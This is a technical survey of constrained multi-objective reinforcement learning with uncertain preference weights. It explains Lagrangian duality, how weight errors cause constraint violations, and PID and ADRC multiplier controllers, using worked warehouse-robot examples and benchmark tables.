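# Constraint satisfaction in multi-objective reinforcement learning under uncertain preferences

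## Objectives, preference weights and constraints

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent observes a situation, takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and enters a new situation. Over many repetitions, it shifts towards behaviour that earns more total reward.

Textbook reinforcement learning has a single reward, but most practical problems involve several conflicting aims. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) includes the case of a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant, which has to produce energy, keep water back for irrigation and avoid floods. Multi-objective reinforcement learning gives each aim its own reward signal and expresses the trade-off through preference weights, numbers that set how much each aim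 counts. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent maximizes its reward while keeping quantities such as collisions or energy use below a set limit.

Combining weighted objectives with constraints is harder when the weights are uncertain. An agent that uses the wrong weights can choose a trade-off its users dislike, and in some designs it can also violate a constraint.

### Policies and returns

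The standard model is the Markov decision process. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier states or actions.

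A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In general, it can depend on everything that has happened so far and can choose actions at random. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, and if it is also deterministic, it always chooses the same action in that state. Deterministic policies are easier to run and to justify. Grand-Clément points out that it is awkward to explain to medical staff that a treatment was chosen at random.

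The return of one run is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards discounted. Since runs vary by chance, the value of a policy π is its expected return:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r_t\Big],\qquad 0\le\gamma<1.$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and γ is the discount factor. The closer γ is to 1, the more weight distant rewards get. Safety experiments often drop the discount and add up everything over an episode, which is a run of limited length.

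### Several objectives and their weights

With several objectives, the reward at each step is a vector, and so is the value of a policy, $(J_1(\pi),\dots,J_n(\pi))$. Policies therefore can't always be ranked. If one policy generates more electricity and another causes fewer floods, the model doesn't determine which is better. The only uncontroversial comparison is Pareto dominance. A policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of values achieved by policies that no other policy dominates.

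To pick a point on the front, someone has to supply a preference. The usual device is linear scalarisation, which turns the vector into one number:

$$J_w(\pi)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i J_i(\pi),\qquad w_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i w_i=1.$$

For any fixed weights $w$ this is an ordinary single-reward problem, which explains much of its popularity. (Conventions differ a little. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, scale the weights so that the largest equals one, and converting between the two forms is straightforward.)

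Weights control outcomes only indirectly. Hayes and colleagues warn that an engineer who wants twice the power output can't get it just by doubling the weight on power, because the relation between weights and outcomes may well be non-linear. Linear scalarisation also misses policies in concave regions of a Pareto front. These policies are undominated, but under every choice of weights, a policy on one side of the region or the other scores higher. Randomising between policies can achieve the missing trade-offs on average, but this suits some applications badly. For example, a randomised plan might usually manage a reservoir well but occasionally drain it.

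Training a separate policy for every weighting is wasteful because similar weightings call for similar behaviour. A preference-conditioned policy instead takes the weights as an input. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proposed an early deep-learning version, a network whose value estimates for each objective depend on the weights. During training, the algorithm typically draws new weights for each episode and rewards the agent according to them. If training goes well, a user can then enter any weights and get matching behaviour without retraining.

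### Adding a limit

A constrained Markov decision process adds a second signal, the cost, which the agent should keep down. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the problem in the form that most of the field uses. With $J_C(\pi)$ for the expected total cost of an episode and $d$ for the threshold, it reads:

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d.$$

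The constraint violation of a policy is the amount by which $J_C(\pi)$ exceeds $d$, and zero if it doesn't.

The limit applies to an expectation, so single episodes may exceed it as long as others stay far enough below it. A commuting example from Hayes and colleagues applies here. If an employee with flexible hours can be late on some days and early on others, only the average matters, but if the employer fines every late arrival, the average is the wrong measure. Some authors therefore apply the constraint over shorter periods. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes cumulative safety, which limits the expected total over an episode, from stepwise safety, which limits the expected cost at an individual step. A stepwise limit stops an agent from using its whole allowance in one dangerous step, but does not by itself prevent slow depletion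 of a shared budget.

For example, a warehouse robot earns reward for delivering parcels and incurs cost for bumping into shelves. Its owner has set a threshold of 4 on the expected cost per shift. The robot has three available policies.

| Policy | Expected reward | Expected cost | Within the threshold of 4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | No |
| B | 8 | 4 | Yes |
| C | 5 | 1 | Yes |

B is the best policy within the threshold. A delivers more but violates it, while C is safer than the owner asked for and delivers less.

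Putting several objectives and several costs together gives the constrained multi-objective problem. Kim and colleagues state it as maximising every $J_i(\pi)$ while keeping each expected cost $J_{C_k}(\pi)$ at or below its own threshold $d_k$. Since no policy usually maximises everything, the answer is again a front, this time among the policies that respect the limits. Preference weights then select one point on it. With linear weights, which Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *An Offline Adaptation Framework for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, also assume, the problem becomes:

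$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i J_i(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{C_k}(\pi)\le d_k,\quad k=1,\dots,K.$$

With one objective this reduces to ordinary constrained reinforcement learning, and with no costs it reduces to the multi-objective kind.

Li and colleagues explain that computing the ordinary Pareto front first and then removing the unsafe policies fails, because a policy can be undominated among the safe ones even though an unsafe policy beats it on every objective. In the robot example, A beats B on reward, the only objective, so this method would discard B before checking the costs.

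The problem also needs at least one policy that satisfies every constraint. Proofs in this area commonly assume that some policy does so with a margin (the Slater condition), as C does in the table. In practice, an engineer who sets several thresholds by hand may not know whether any policy can meet them all.

In the formula above, the weights $w$ appear only in the objective, so an error in them can change which permitted policy the agent prefers but doesn't change the set of permitted policies. The method in *A Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Huang, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2022) instead treats cost as another objective and learns the weights that meet the limit. When meeting the limit depends on a weight in this way, an error in the weight can cause a violation.

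### Three ways of not knowing the weights

Authors use "unknown preferences" for situations that have rather little in common, and a method built for one may be useless in another.

Sometimes the weights are fixed but unknown, and the task is to estimate them. A driver may consistently balance speed against energy use in the same way but be unable to express that balance as 0.7 and 0.3. Lin and colleagues infer the weights from a few demonstrations, arguing that it is easier to pick out examples of cautious driving than to find the numbers that produce it. In their setting, the safety threshold is also hidden. The user's ranking of sample outcomes can also provide evidence, an approach Hayes and colleagues describe as interactive decision support. Because the true weights are fixed, more evidence should bring the estimate closer to them.

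In other cases the weights become known exactly, but only after training. Hayes and colleagues mention weights that correspond to market prices, which are unknown during training but can be observed later. The agent does not need to infer such weights, but training has to prepare a good policy for every weighting that might occur. Li and colleagues study a strict version in which the agent explores the environment once, with no preference given, and must then compute a policy for any preference without further interaction. The exploration data must therefore suffice for all weightings, and under a safety constraint the agent may use only safe policies to collect the data.

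Weights can also vary between people or over time. The reservoir has many stakeholders, who prefer different water levels. Disagreement is harmless if each user can have a separate policy or enter weights into a preference-conditioned one. But these stakeholders share one dam, so someone must find a compromise or use a worst-case criterion to protect whoever fares worst. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) already noted that when learning and acting overlap, weights are better described as dynamic than as unknown.

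Change is more than a nuisance for estimation; it alters what evidence is worth. Bui and Huynh (2026), in *BECON*, study agents whose preference weights and cost limits drift during an episode, while the weights and limits displayed to the agent may be noisy or out of date. Their method infers the current weights from the last $L$ steps of interaction. Assuming that those steps are informative enough, they bound the expected error of the inferred weights by

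$$\frac{A}{\sqrt{L}}+\frac{L+1}{2}\sqrt{2}\,\rho,$$

where $A$ is a constant and ρ is the rate of drift. The first term shrinks with a longer history, as in any statistical estimate. The second grows, because old observations reflect preferences that no longer hold. With ρ at zero the second term vanishes and more history always helps, which is the case of fixed weights. With any drift at all there is a best history length, roughly proportional to $(A/\rho)^{2/3}$, and an error that no amount of extra history will remove.

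A deployed system may well face a mixture: a new user with unknown tastes, whose tastes then change.

### Uncertainty about the environment

A large related literature studies uncertainty about the dynamics instead of preferences. In a robust Markov decision process, the transition probabilities are uncertain, and the agent looks for a policy that does well under the least favourable probabilities in some set. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) adds a constraint, so the agent maximises its worst-case reward while its worst-case performance on the constrained quantity must also meet a threshold. The least favourable model depends on the policy, so the agent can't find it once and then plan against it.

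In the robot example, if the owner does not know how much deliveries matter relative to bumps, the numbers in the table still hold, but the owner is unsure which row to choose. If the floor might be slippery, the numbers themselves are uncertain, and B's cost may turn out to be 6 on the real floor. Hayes and colleagues also distinguish changes in preferences from changes in dynamics, and Bui and Huynh hold the environment fixed in their experiments to isolate the drift in preferences and limits. The mathematics overlaps, since uncertain weights amount to an uncertain reward, and Grand-Clément's notes connect robust decision processes with worst-case choices of the weights. But protecting against one kind of uncertainty does not automatically protect against the other.

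In experiments, errors also arise because the agent learns the costs of its policies from limited data. Liu and colleagues found this to be a serious problem in offline learning, where the agent trains on recorded data without interacting with the environment. Methods that underestimate future cost apply too little penalty and produce policies that take too much risk, while methods that overestimate it produce policies that are too cautious. So when a policy breaks its limit in a test, the cause may be inaccurate cost estimates as well as the weights.

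### What experiments measure

Studies of multi-objective reinforcement learning often measure performance by average utility or hypervolume. To compute average utility, researchers run the policy that the method produces for each weighting in a target list, score each outcome with the same weights, and average the scores. Hypervolume is the size of the region of outcomes, bounded by a fixed reference point, that the method's policies match or beat. It doesn't depend on the weights, and it rises when policies improve or spread over more of the Pareto front. Bui and Huynh use a feasible hypervolume, which counts only policies that satisfy the cost threshold and equals zero if none does. Two of the four rival methods in their comparison scored zero on a simulated hopping robot because none of those methods' policies met the threshold.

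Hypervolume depends on the reference point and favours the middle of the front. Expected utility, a variant of average utility, credits each weighting with the best policy in the collection, even if the agent would not have used that policy when given those weights. In *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) show that an agent can therefore do well on standard measures while ignoring the user's weights. They propose checking this directly by varying the weights, recording the returns, and computing the rank correlation between weight and return for each objective. This matters when preferences are uncertain, because even a perfect estimate of the weights doesn't help if the policy doesn't respond to them.

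Most offline safety experiments normalise reward and cost by the convention that Liu and colleagues set. Normalised reward places a policy's return on a scale between the lowest and highest returns observed for the task. Normalised cost is the policy's cost divided by the threshold, so any value above 1 is a violation. The two need to be read together, because a policy can earn a high reward while violating the constraint. On a task that limits the speed of a simulated running robot, one method in their benchmark reached a normalised reward of 1.05, above the reference range, at a normalised cost of 18.21. Imitating only the safe recordings gave a reward of 0.88 at a cost of 0.54. A low cost is also weak evidence of a good policy on its own, because an agent that barely moves rarely hits anything.

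Averaging costs can hide constraint violations. Liu and colleagues average each result over three thresholds, 20 episodes and three random seeds, and then average again over tasks. One of their methods, the Constrained Decision Transformer, has a mean normalised cost of 1.01 on a suite of fifteen tasks, just above the limit of 1, but it exceeded the limit on nine of them, by up to 68 per cent. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) also counts a policy as safe if its normalised cost, averaged over evaluation episodes, is at most 1. Lin and colleagues are stricter about differences between preferences, which matter most here. In their tests with several objectives, they group all the target weightings that share a threshold and report the maximum cost in the group. A mean over the group could be below the limit even if the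 policy for one user exceeded it.

Some papers instead report a violation rate, which is how often the cost exceeds the limit. This rate depends heavily on how tight the limit is. In Bui and Huynh's drifting-preference tests, their method had a violation rate of zero on all eight tasks, but the three rival methods also had a rate of zero in 21 of 24 cases and never exceeded 0.0024. With limits that loose, the violation rate can't distinguish the methods, which differ instead in reward and average cost.

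Finally, the timing of violations matters. Many constrained algorithms break the limit repeatedly during learning and settle below it by the end. This is harmless in a simulator, and results usually describe only the finished policy. On a physical robot, however, every exploratory policy acts in the real world. Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy their algorithms execute while learning satisfies the constraints. This guarantee requires the agent to start with a strictly safe policy and know that policy's constraint costs. If it knows the policy but not the costs, it can estimate them cautiously and keep the guarantee. If it knows neither, some violations occur during learning, but their total stays below a constant however long learning continues. Offline methods avoid violations during training because they learn only from recorded data, but they can still break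 the limit at deployment.

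## How an error in the weights becomes a constraint violation

A threshold limits expected cost, for example to 4 per shift, while a preference weight sets a trade-off between objectives, such as how many deliveries one bump is worth. Optimisation theory connects the two through the Lagrange multiplier, which is a penalty on each unit of cost. Several methods for uncertain preferences use this connection to replace the threshold with a weight, which they then estimate. If the estimate is too low, it penalises cost too little and the agent may break the limit.

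### From a threshold to a weight

For a policy π and a multiplier $m\ge 0$, the Lagrangian is

$$L(\pi,m)=J(\pi)-m\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big).$$

A policy over the threshold pays $m$ for each unit of excess, and a policy under it earns $m$ for each unit it leaves unused. A permitted policy therefore scores at least its own reward. It follows that for any $m$, the highest achievable score is an upper bound on the best permitted reward. The dual problem is to find the multiplier that makes this bound as low as possible:

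$$\max_{\pi:\,J_C(\pi)\le d} J(\pi)\;\le\;\min_{m\ge 0}\,\max_{\pi}\,L(\pi,m).$$

The difference between the two sides is the duality gap. It can be positive when a problem isn't convex, and constrained reinforcement learning isn't convex in the policy. But *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is zero if the reward and cost signals are bounded, some policy satisfies every constraint with a margin (the Slater condition again), and the agent can choose any policy, including randomised ones.

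The proof describes each policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there. Expected reward and expected cost are both linear in these frequencies, and any weighted average of two policies' frequencies can be achieved by some policy. For example, if one policy earns 10 at a cost of 8 and another earns 8 at a cost of 4, equal weights give a policy that earns 9 at a cost of 6. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the cost threshold, so the duality gap is zero.

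To read the multiplier as a weight, take the optimal $m$ and drop the term $md$, which is the same for every policy. Dividing the rest by $1+m$ leaves the ranking of policies unchanged:

$$\frac{1}{1+m}\,J(\pi)+\frac{m}{1+m}\,\big(-J_C(\pi)\big).$$

This is linear scalarisation with the negative of the cost as an extra objective, weighted $m/(1+m)$. With several objectives and costs, Lin and colleagues append the optimal multipliers to the preference weights and rescale the result to sum to one. They call the constrained problem "uniquely equivalent" to the unconstrained problem with these extended weights. Treating the problems as equivalent lets them infer a hidden threshold from demonstrations as if it were another preference. The equivalence is weaker than they suggest, but we first consider a case where it holds.

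### Where the robot switches policy

At multiplier $m$, the warehouse robot's three policies score $10-8m$ (A), $8-4m$ (B) and $5-m$ (C). A and B tie at $m=0.5$, and B and C tie at $m=1$.

| Multiplier | Cost weight | Policy chosen | Reward | Cost | Outcome at a threshold of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Below 1/3 | A | 10 | 8 | Violation of 4 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1/3 to 1/2 | B | 8 | 4 | Best permitted policy |
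| Above 1 | Above 1/2 | C | 5 | 1 | Permitted, but 3 units of reward lost |

Every multiplier from 0.5 to 1 solves the dual problem and gives it a value of 8. This equals B's reward, so the duality gap is zero, as the theorem requires.

Any cost weight from 0.34 to 0.49 gives policy B, so an error that keeps the estimate within this range has no effect. If the estimate slips from 0.34 to 0.33, however, the robot switches to A and its expected cost rises from 4 to 8. If the estimate rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the robot switches to C and its reward falls from 8 to 5. An estimator's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how often it will cause violations, which depends on how close the true weight is to a switching point.

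With a single cost, raising the multiplier never raises the cost of the chosen policy, because it lowers the scores of higher-cost policies more than those of lower-cost ones. An overestimate therefore errs only towards caution, and the robot delivers less than it could. An underestimate can produce a policy that the owner has ruled out. A earns 2 more units than B, but the threshold means that the owner won't accept extra deliveries in exchange for a cost above 4. Lin and colleagues trace violations in their method to underestimated cost weights, and they deliberately shift those estimates upwards.

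Real tasks show similar sensitivity. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) mapped the trade-off between return and cost on eight safety tasks and found the outcome highly sensitive to the multiplier. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give an example from ordinary deep learning in which at least half of a network's parameters had to be removed. Finding the right penalty by bisection took seven full training runs. They also point out that relaxing a threshold visibly changes the specification, whereas lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement but can pass for routine tuning.

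### Errors in the other weights

The right multiplier depends on the weights of the ordinary objectives, so an error in those weights can also violate the limit. Suppose quietness is a second objective and A, B and C are equally quiet. One owner gives deliveries and quietness a weight of 0.5 each. Deliveries now count half as much as before, so the robot chooses B for multipliers between 0.25 and 0.5, and the engineer sets the multiplier to 0.3. A second owner, with the same threshold of 4, gives deliveries a weight of 0.9. For this owner, the robot chooses B only for multipliers between 0.45 and 0.9. At 0.3 it chooses A and violates the limit, even though the multiplier is unchanged and the cost estimates are correct.

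An engineer might respond by setting the cost weight very high. With one cost, this does eventually work. Suppose a known policy has reward $J^{\dagger}$ and cost $C^{\dagger}$ below the threshold, and no policy earns more than $J_{\max}$. Whatever policy the agent chooses must score at least as well as the known one, which keeps its cost within the limit whenever

$$m\;\ge\;\frac{J_{\max}-J^{\dagger}}{d-C^{\dagger}}.$$

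With C as the known policy and a threshold of 4, this gives $m\ge 5/3$, or a cost weight of at least 5/8. At that weight the robot runs C, so the guarantee reduces the reward by 3 units.

With several costs, this protection can fail because a reduction in one cost can offset an excess in another. Al Ozaibi, Toquebiau and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Feasible Scalarizations in Constrained Markov Decision Processes Using a Stochastic Meta-Policy*, therefore warn that a heavy weight on safety doesn't strictly guarantee that a policy meets its constraints.

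### When the right weight gives the wrong policy

Now suppose the owner lowers the threshold to 3. B's cost exceeds it, and C's is 2 units below it. The robot does best by running B on a random two-thirds of shifts and C on the rest, which gives an expected cost of exactly 3 and an expected reward of 7.

The dual problem has one solution, $m=1$, and its value is also 7, so the gap is still zero. But at $m=1$, B scores $8-4=4$ and C scores $5-1=4$, so every mixture of the two also scores 4. A solver with exactly the right weight may therefore return B, which breaks the limit by 1, or C, which earns 2 units less than the best value. Changing the weight doesn't help, since a multiplier slightly below 1 selects B and one slightly above 1 selects C. A zero duality gap means that the two problems have the same best value, but solving one may not give a policy that solves the other.

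In a blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), Szepesvári calls the mistaken inference "the scalarization fallacy". With fixed weights, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, which always has a deterministic optimal policy, but some constrained problems have only randomised optimal policies. In those problems, at least one deterministic policy scores highest at the optimal multiplier but does not solve the constrained problem. Even then, with $n$ constraints, some optimal policy randomises in at most $n$ states.

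He compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays the three moves with equal probability, every strategy has the same expected winnings, but only equal probabilities leave the opponent nothing to exploit. In the robot's case, only the mixture with a cost of exactly 3 gives no reason to adjust the multiplier. The multiplier should rise if the robot runs B and fall if it runs C.

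*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two constraints in which the weights are even less useful. An agent moves between a base and two regions. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. The agent can solve the problem by tossing a fair coin at every step to choose its move, and it then spends a third of its time at the base and a third in each region.

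The base gives a reward of 1 per step, and each region gives a reward equal to its multiplier. If both multipliers are below 1, the agent returns to the base at every opportunity and spends half its time there, which leaves too little for the two regions. If either multiplier is above 1, the agent stays permanently in the region with the larger multiplier and neglects the other. If both equal 1, every place gives the same reward and all policies tie, so the agent cannot determine what to do from the weights even if it knows the right ones exactly.

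Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that every solution of the constrained problem is among the highest-scoring policies at the optimal multipliers, but a highest-scoring policy may not be a solution. Maximizing the score is certain to recover a solution only when a single policy scores highest, and Lin and colleagues' phrase "uniquely equivalent" needs this qualification. The robot has a single highest-scoring policy at a threshold of 4 with a multiplier strictly between 0.5 and 1. Every threshold from 1 to 8 except 1, 4 and 8 requires a mixture. A task with many more policies would probably have smaller jumps between neighbouring policies, so a badly resolved tie would cause smaller violations.

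### Multipliers that keep moving

Most constrained algorithms adjust the multiplier as they run, raising it when the cost exceeds the threshold and lowering it when the cost is below it. Suppose the robot's multiplier starts at 0.95 and changes after each shift by 0.1 times the difference between the cost and 3. The robot soon falls into a cycle of two shifts of B and one of C. Its average cost is 3 and its average reward is 7, which is optimal, although neither policy is optimal by itself.

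Stopping the algorithm and deploying the current policy therefore risks a violation. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead train a policy that takes the multipliers as an input, and keep updating the multipliers after deployment. They prove that the long-run averages then satisfy the constraints with probability one, with a loss of reward that shrinks in proportion to the step size of the updates. In a simulation with four regions that required 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of the agent's time, all 100 test runs met every requirement. Averaging all the policies from training also works in principle, but with neural networks it would require storing every policy.

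This also explains how two results that seem to conflict can both be right. Paternain and colleagues prove convergence for an algorithm that finds a nearly optimal policy before each small change in the multiplier. Szepesvári argues that an algorithm can't settle if its policy adapts faster than its multiplier, and in his simulation the policy swings between its deterministic extremes. The convergence proof concerns the value of the dual problem, not the policy. Szepesvári proposes making the multiplier adapt faster than the policy. In his one-state test this converged, though slowly and with oscillations he found worrying.

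A faster multiplier can also switch abruptly between extremes. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that for a fixed policy with mean cost $c$ and cost limit $d$, the multiplier $m$ minimises $m(d-c)$, which is linear in $m$. The exact solution is therefore zero when there is slack and the largest allowed value when there is a violation, even if the cost estimates are perfect. The paper adds a quadratic term so that the multiplier changes continuously with the cost.

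### Fronts with dents

The tie at a threshold of 3 at least includes the right mixture of policies. If the owner doesn't let the robot randomise between policies, there may be no weight that selects the best permitted one. For example, a new policy D with a reward of 6 and a cost of 3 would be the best single policy at this threshold, since B's cost is too high and C earns only 5. But D scores $6-3m$, which beats B only when $m$ is above 2 and beats C only when $m$ is below 0.5. No weight therefore selects D, and D isn't part of the tie at $m=1$. The dual value is still 7 but the best permitted policy earns 6, so the duality gap is now 1.

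On a plot of reward against cost, policies with equal scores lie on a straight line of slope $m$, and the agent picks the policy on the highest such line. D lies below the segment joining B and C, so any line through D has B or C above it. Changing the weight changes only the slope of the line, so no weight makes the agent pick D.

Ramirez and colleagues give an example in which every intermediate solution lies on a non-convex part of the trade-off curve. The task is to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below a limit $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. At the correct solution, $\sin x$ equals the limit. For any penalty coefficient below 1, the weighted sum is lowest at $x=\pi/2$, where $\sin x$ is 1 and the constraint is violated. For any coefficient above 1, it is lowest at $x=0$, which satisfies the constraint but makes $\cos x$ as large as possible. Using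 the exact Lagrange multiplier doesn't fix this. With a limit of 0.5, the multiplier is about 0.58, so the minimum still violates the constraint.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters in reinforcement learning. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defends linear weights by arguing that, for discounted problems with stationary policies, the achievable outcomes form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and no dents. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) reports an experiment on a concave version of Deep-Sea Treasure, a standard test in which a submarine trades treasure value against travel time. Linear scalarisation with 11 different weightings failed to find the solutions in the dents. Pareto Q-learning, which keeps track of undominated outcomes instead of a single weighted score, found most of them.

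The disagreement is mostly about which policies the agent may use. *Divide and Conquer* (2024) explains that randomised policies guarantee a convex front, while deterministic ones can leave concave regions. Li and colleagues likewise note that their convexity result depends on allowing all randomised policies. Even with all of these policies allowed, the polytope argument doesn't rule out ties. Weights can single out a corner of the polytope, but on a flat face many outcomes can share the highest score, as the mixtures of B and C do.

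Neural-network policies fall somewhere in between. Paternain and colleagues show that the duality gap stays small if the network can closely approximate any randomised policy. Their bound on the gap is proportional to the approximation error divided by $1-\gamma$, so a discount factor of 0.99 multiplies the error by 100. They concede that most networks in use don't meet the condition, because these networks output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. Such a network may be unable to represent a mixture of two very different actions.

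*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) recommends an alternative way to combine the objectives, Tchebycheff scalarisation, which scores each policy by its largest weighted shortfall from the best achievable value of each objective. Li and colleagues use a smoothed version within the set of safe policies and prove that all solutions for a given strictly positive weighting have the same value on every objective, so ties between policies are harmless.

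Another option is to keep the threshold as a constraint. D is then the answer by definition, because it has the highest reward at a cost of at most 3. Ramirez and colleagues note that this formulation can reach every point on a Pareto front, including those in its concave parts. Finding the policy may still be hard. Szepesvári cites a proof that even checking whether any deterministic policy meets a set of constraints is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. Standard multiplier updates don't avoid the difficulty, because they choose each policy by a weighted sum and would never try D. Ramirez and colleagues did solve the cosine problem correctly with a moving multiplier, but only after strongly damping its updates. The next section describes a test of Huang and colleagues' method, which learns the weights, on a toy problem with a concave front.

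## Learning the weights when the threshold is known

An engineer who knows the threshold but not the matching cost weight can search for the weight by training an agent with a guess, measuring the cost of its policy, correcting the guess, and repeating. The moving multipliers described in the previous section do this search within a single training run. The gap between the measured cost and the threshold shows which way to correct the weight, so they need no demonstrations or questions to the user.

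### The multiplier as a feedback loop

Lagrangian relaxation, the standard method, is a loop of three steps. The agent runs its current policy $\pi_k$ for some episodes and estimates its expected cost. The algorithm then adjusts the multiplier by a step size $K_I$ times the excess over the threshold, without letting it go below zero:

$$m_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\;m_k+K_I\,(J_C(\pi_k)-d)\big).$$

Finally, the agent updates its policy to increase its reward minus $m_{k+1}$ times its cost, and the loop starts again.

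Costs tend to oscillate under this rule. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, use control theory to explain why. The multiplier is a running total of past excesses, so it keeps rising while the cost is above the threshold, even if the agent has already become much more careful. It peaks just as the cost falls back to the threshold. The penalty is then too high, so the cost drops well below the threshold and the multiplier starts to shrink. The multiplier is lowest when the cost has risen back to the threshold, and the agent breaks the limit again. The multiplier's swings therefore lag a quarter of a cycle behind those of the cost.

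The mathematics is that of a weight on a spring. Take the simpler problem of minimising a function $f(x)$ while keeping $g(x)=0$, and let $x$ and $m$ change continuously, with $m$ growing at the rate $\alpha g(x)$. Following a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr, Stooke and colleagues combine the two movements into one equation:

$$\ddot{x}+A\dot{x}+\alpha\,g(x)\nabla g(x)=0,\qquad A=\nabla^2 f(x)+m\nabla^2 g(x).$$

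The last term pulls $x$ back towards the constraint like a spring, and the middle term acts as friction. If the matrix $A$ is positive definite, the friction opposes movement in every direction and $x$ eventually settles where $g(x)=0$. It may swing past that point many times first, and in a safety problem $x$ violates the constraint during half of each swing.

To add friction, Stooke and colleagues use a PID controller, a common industrial device whose name stands for its proportional, integral and derivative terms. The multiplier becomes

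$$m_k=\max\big(0,\;K_P\,\Delta_k+K_I\,I_k+K_D\,\delta_k\big),$$

where $\Delta_k=J_C(\pi_k)-d$ is the current excess, $I_k=\max(0,I_{k-1}+\Delta_k)$ is the running total, and $\delta_k=\max(0,J_C(\pi_k)-J_C(\pi_{k-1}))$ is the latest rise in cost. The three gains $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ set the strength of each term. With $K_P$ and $K_D$ at zero, the controller reduces to the ordinary update.

Suppose the threshold is 4 and the measured cost falls from 8 to 4 over four rounds. With $K_I=0.05$, the table compares the integral term alone with a version that adds a proportional term of strength $K_P=0.2$. (In a real run the costs would differ too, since the agent responds to the multiplier.)

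| Round | Cost | Excess | Multiplier, integral only | Multiplier, integral and proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

With only the integral term, the penalty is weakest when the violation is worst and peaks when the cost reaches the threshold. The proportional term strengthens the penalty immediately and weakens it as the cost falls. In the spring equation, a proportional term of strength $\beta$ adds $\beta\,\nabla g\nabla g^{\top}$ to $A$, which can increase friction but never reduce it.

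The derivative term can increase the penalty when the cost is rising but still below the threshold. It does not change the penalty when the cost is falling. The integral term is still necessary because when the cost stays at the threshold, the other two terms are zero and only the integral's running total can maintain the penalty.

The right gains also depend on the scale of the rewards. If an engineer multiplies every reward by ten, the best policy stays the same but the right multiplier grows tenfold, so the gains have to grow too. Stooke and colleagues therefore rescale the cost's gradient (the direction in which the cost pushes the policy during learning) to the same length as the reward's. With this change, learning curves on a simple navigation task were nearly identical across a hundredfold range of reward scales.

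### How much damping helps

Stooke and colleagues tested their controller on Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot travels to goals across a floor with randomly placed hazards. With integral control alone, the cost oscillated or overshot in most of the tasks. On one of the harder tasks, with a four-legged robot, a proportional term damped the oscillations at all four cost limits they tried, from 50 to 200, and a derivative term removed overshoot at a limit of 200. A large $K_I$ also damps the oscillations, but the multiplier then jumps between its extremes and the agent earns less reward. On the four tasks they examined in detail, proportional control reduced the total violation over training for values of $K_I$ below about 0.1, which makes $K_I$ easier to choose.

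Damping still leaves many violations during training. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) uses a newer controller, active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which includes the plain and PID updates as special cases. ADRC continuously estimates how far the cost is drifting because of noise and policy changes, and adjusts the multiplier to compensate. The method also replaces the fixed threshold with a target that starts at the agent's current cost and falls smoothly to $d$, which avoids a sharp correction at the start. The table gives the percentage of training spent above the limit on two robot tasks, for four standard learning algorithms.

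| Task | Learning algorithm | Plain multiplier | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car pushing a box | PPO | 68 | 62 | 42 |
| | DDPG | 66 | 52 | 47 |
| | TD3 | 81 | 70 | 41 |
| | TRPO | 55 | 45 | 29 |
| Race car driving to goals | PPO | 81 | 72 | 47 |
| | DDPG | 71 | 72 | 68 |
| | TD3 | 75 | 73 | 71 |
| | TRPO | 64 | 49 | 34 |

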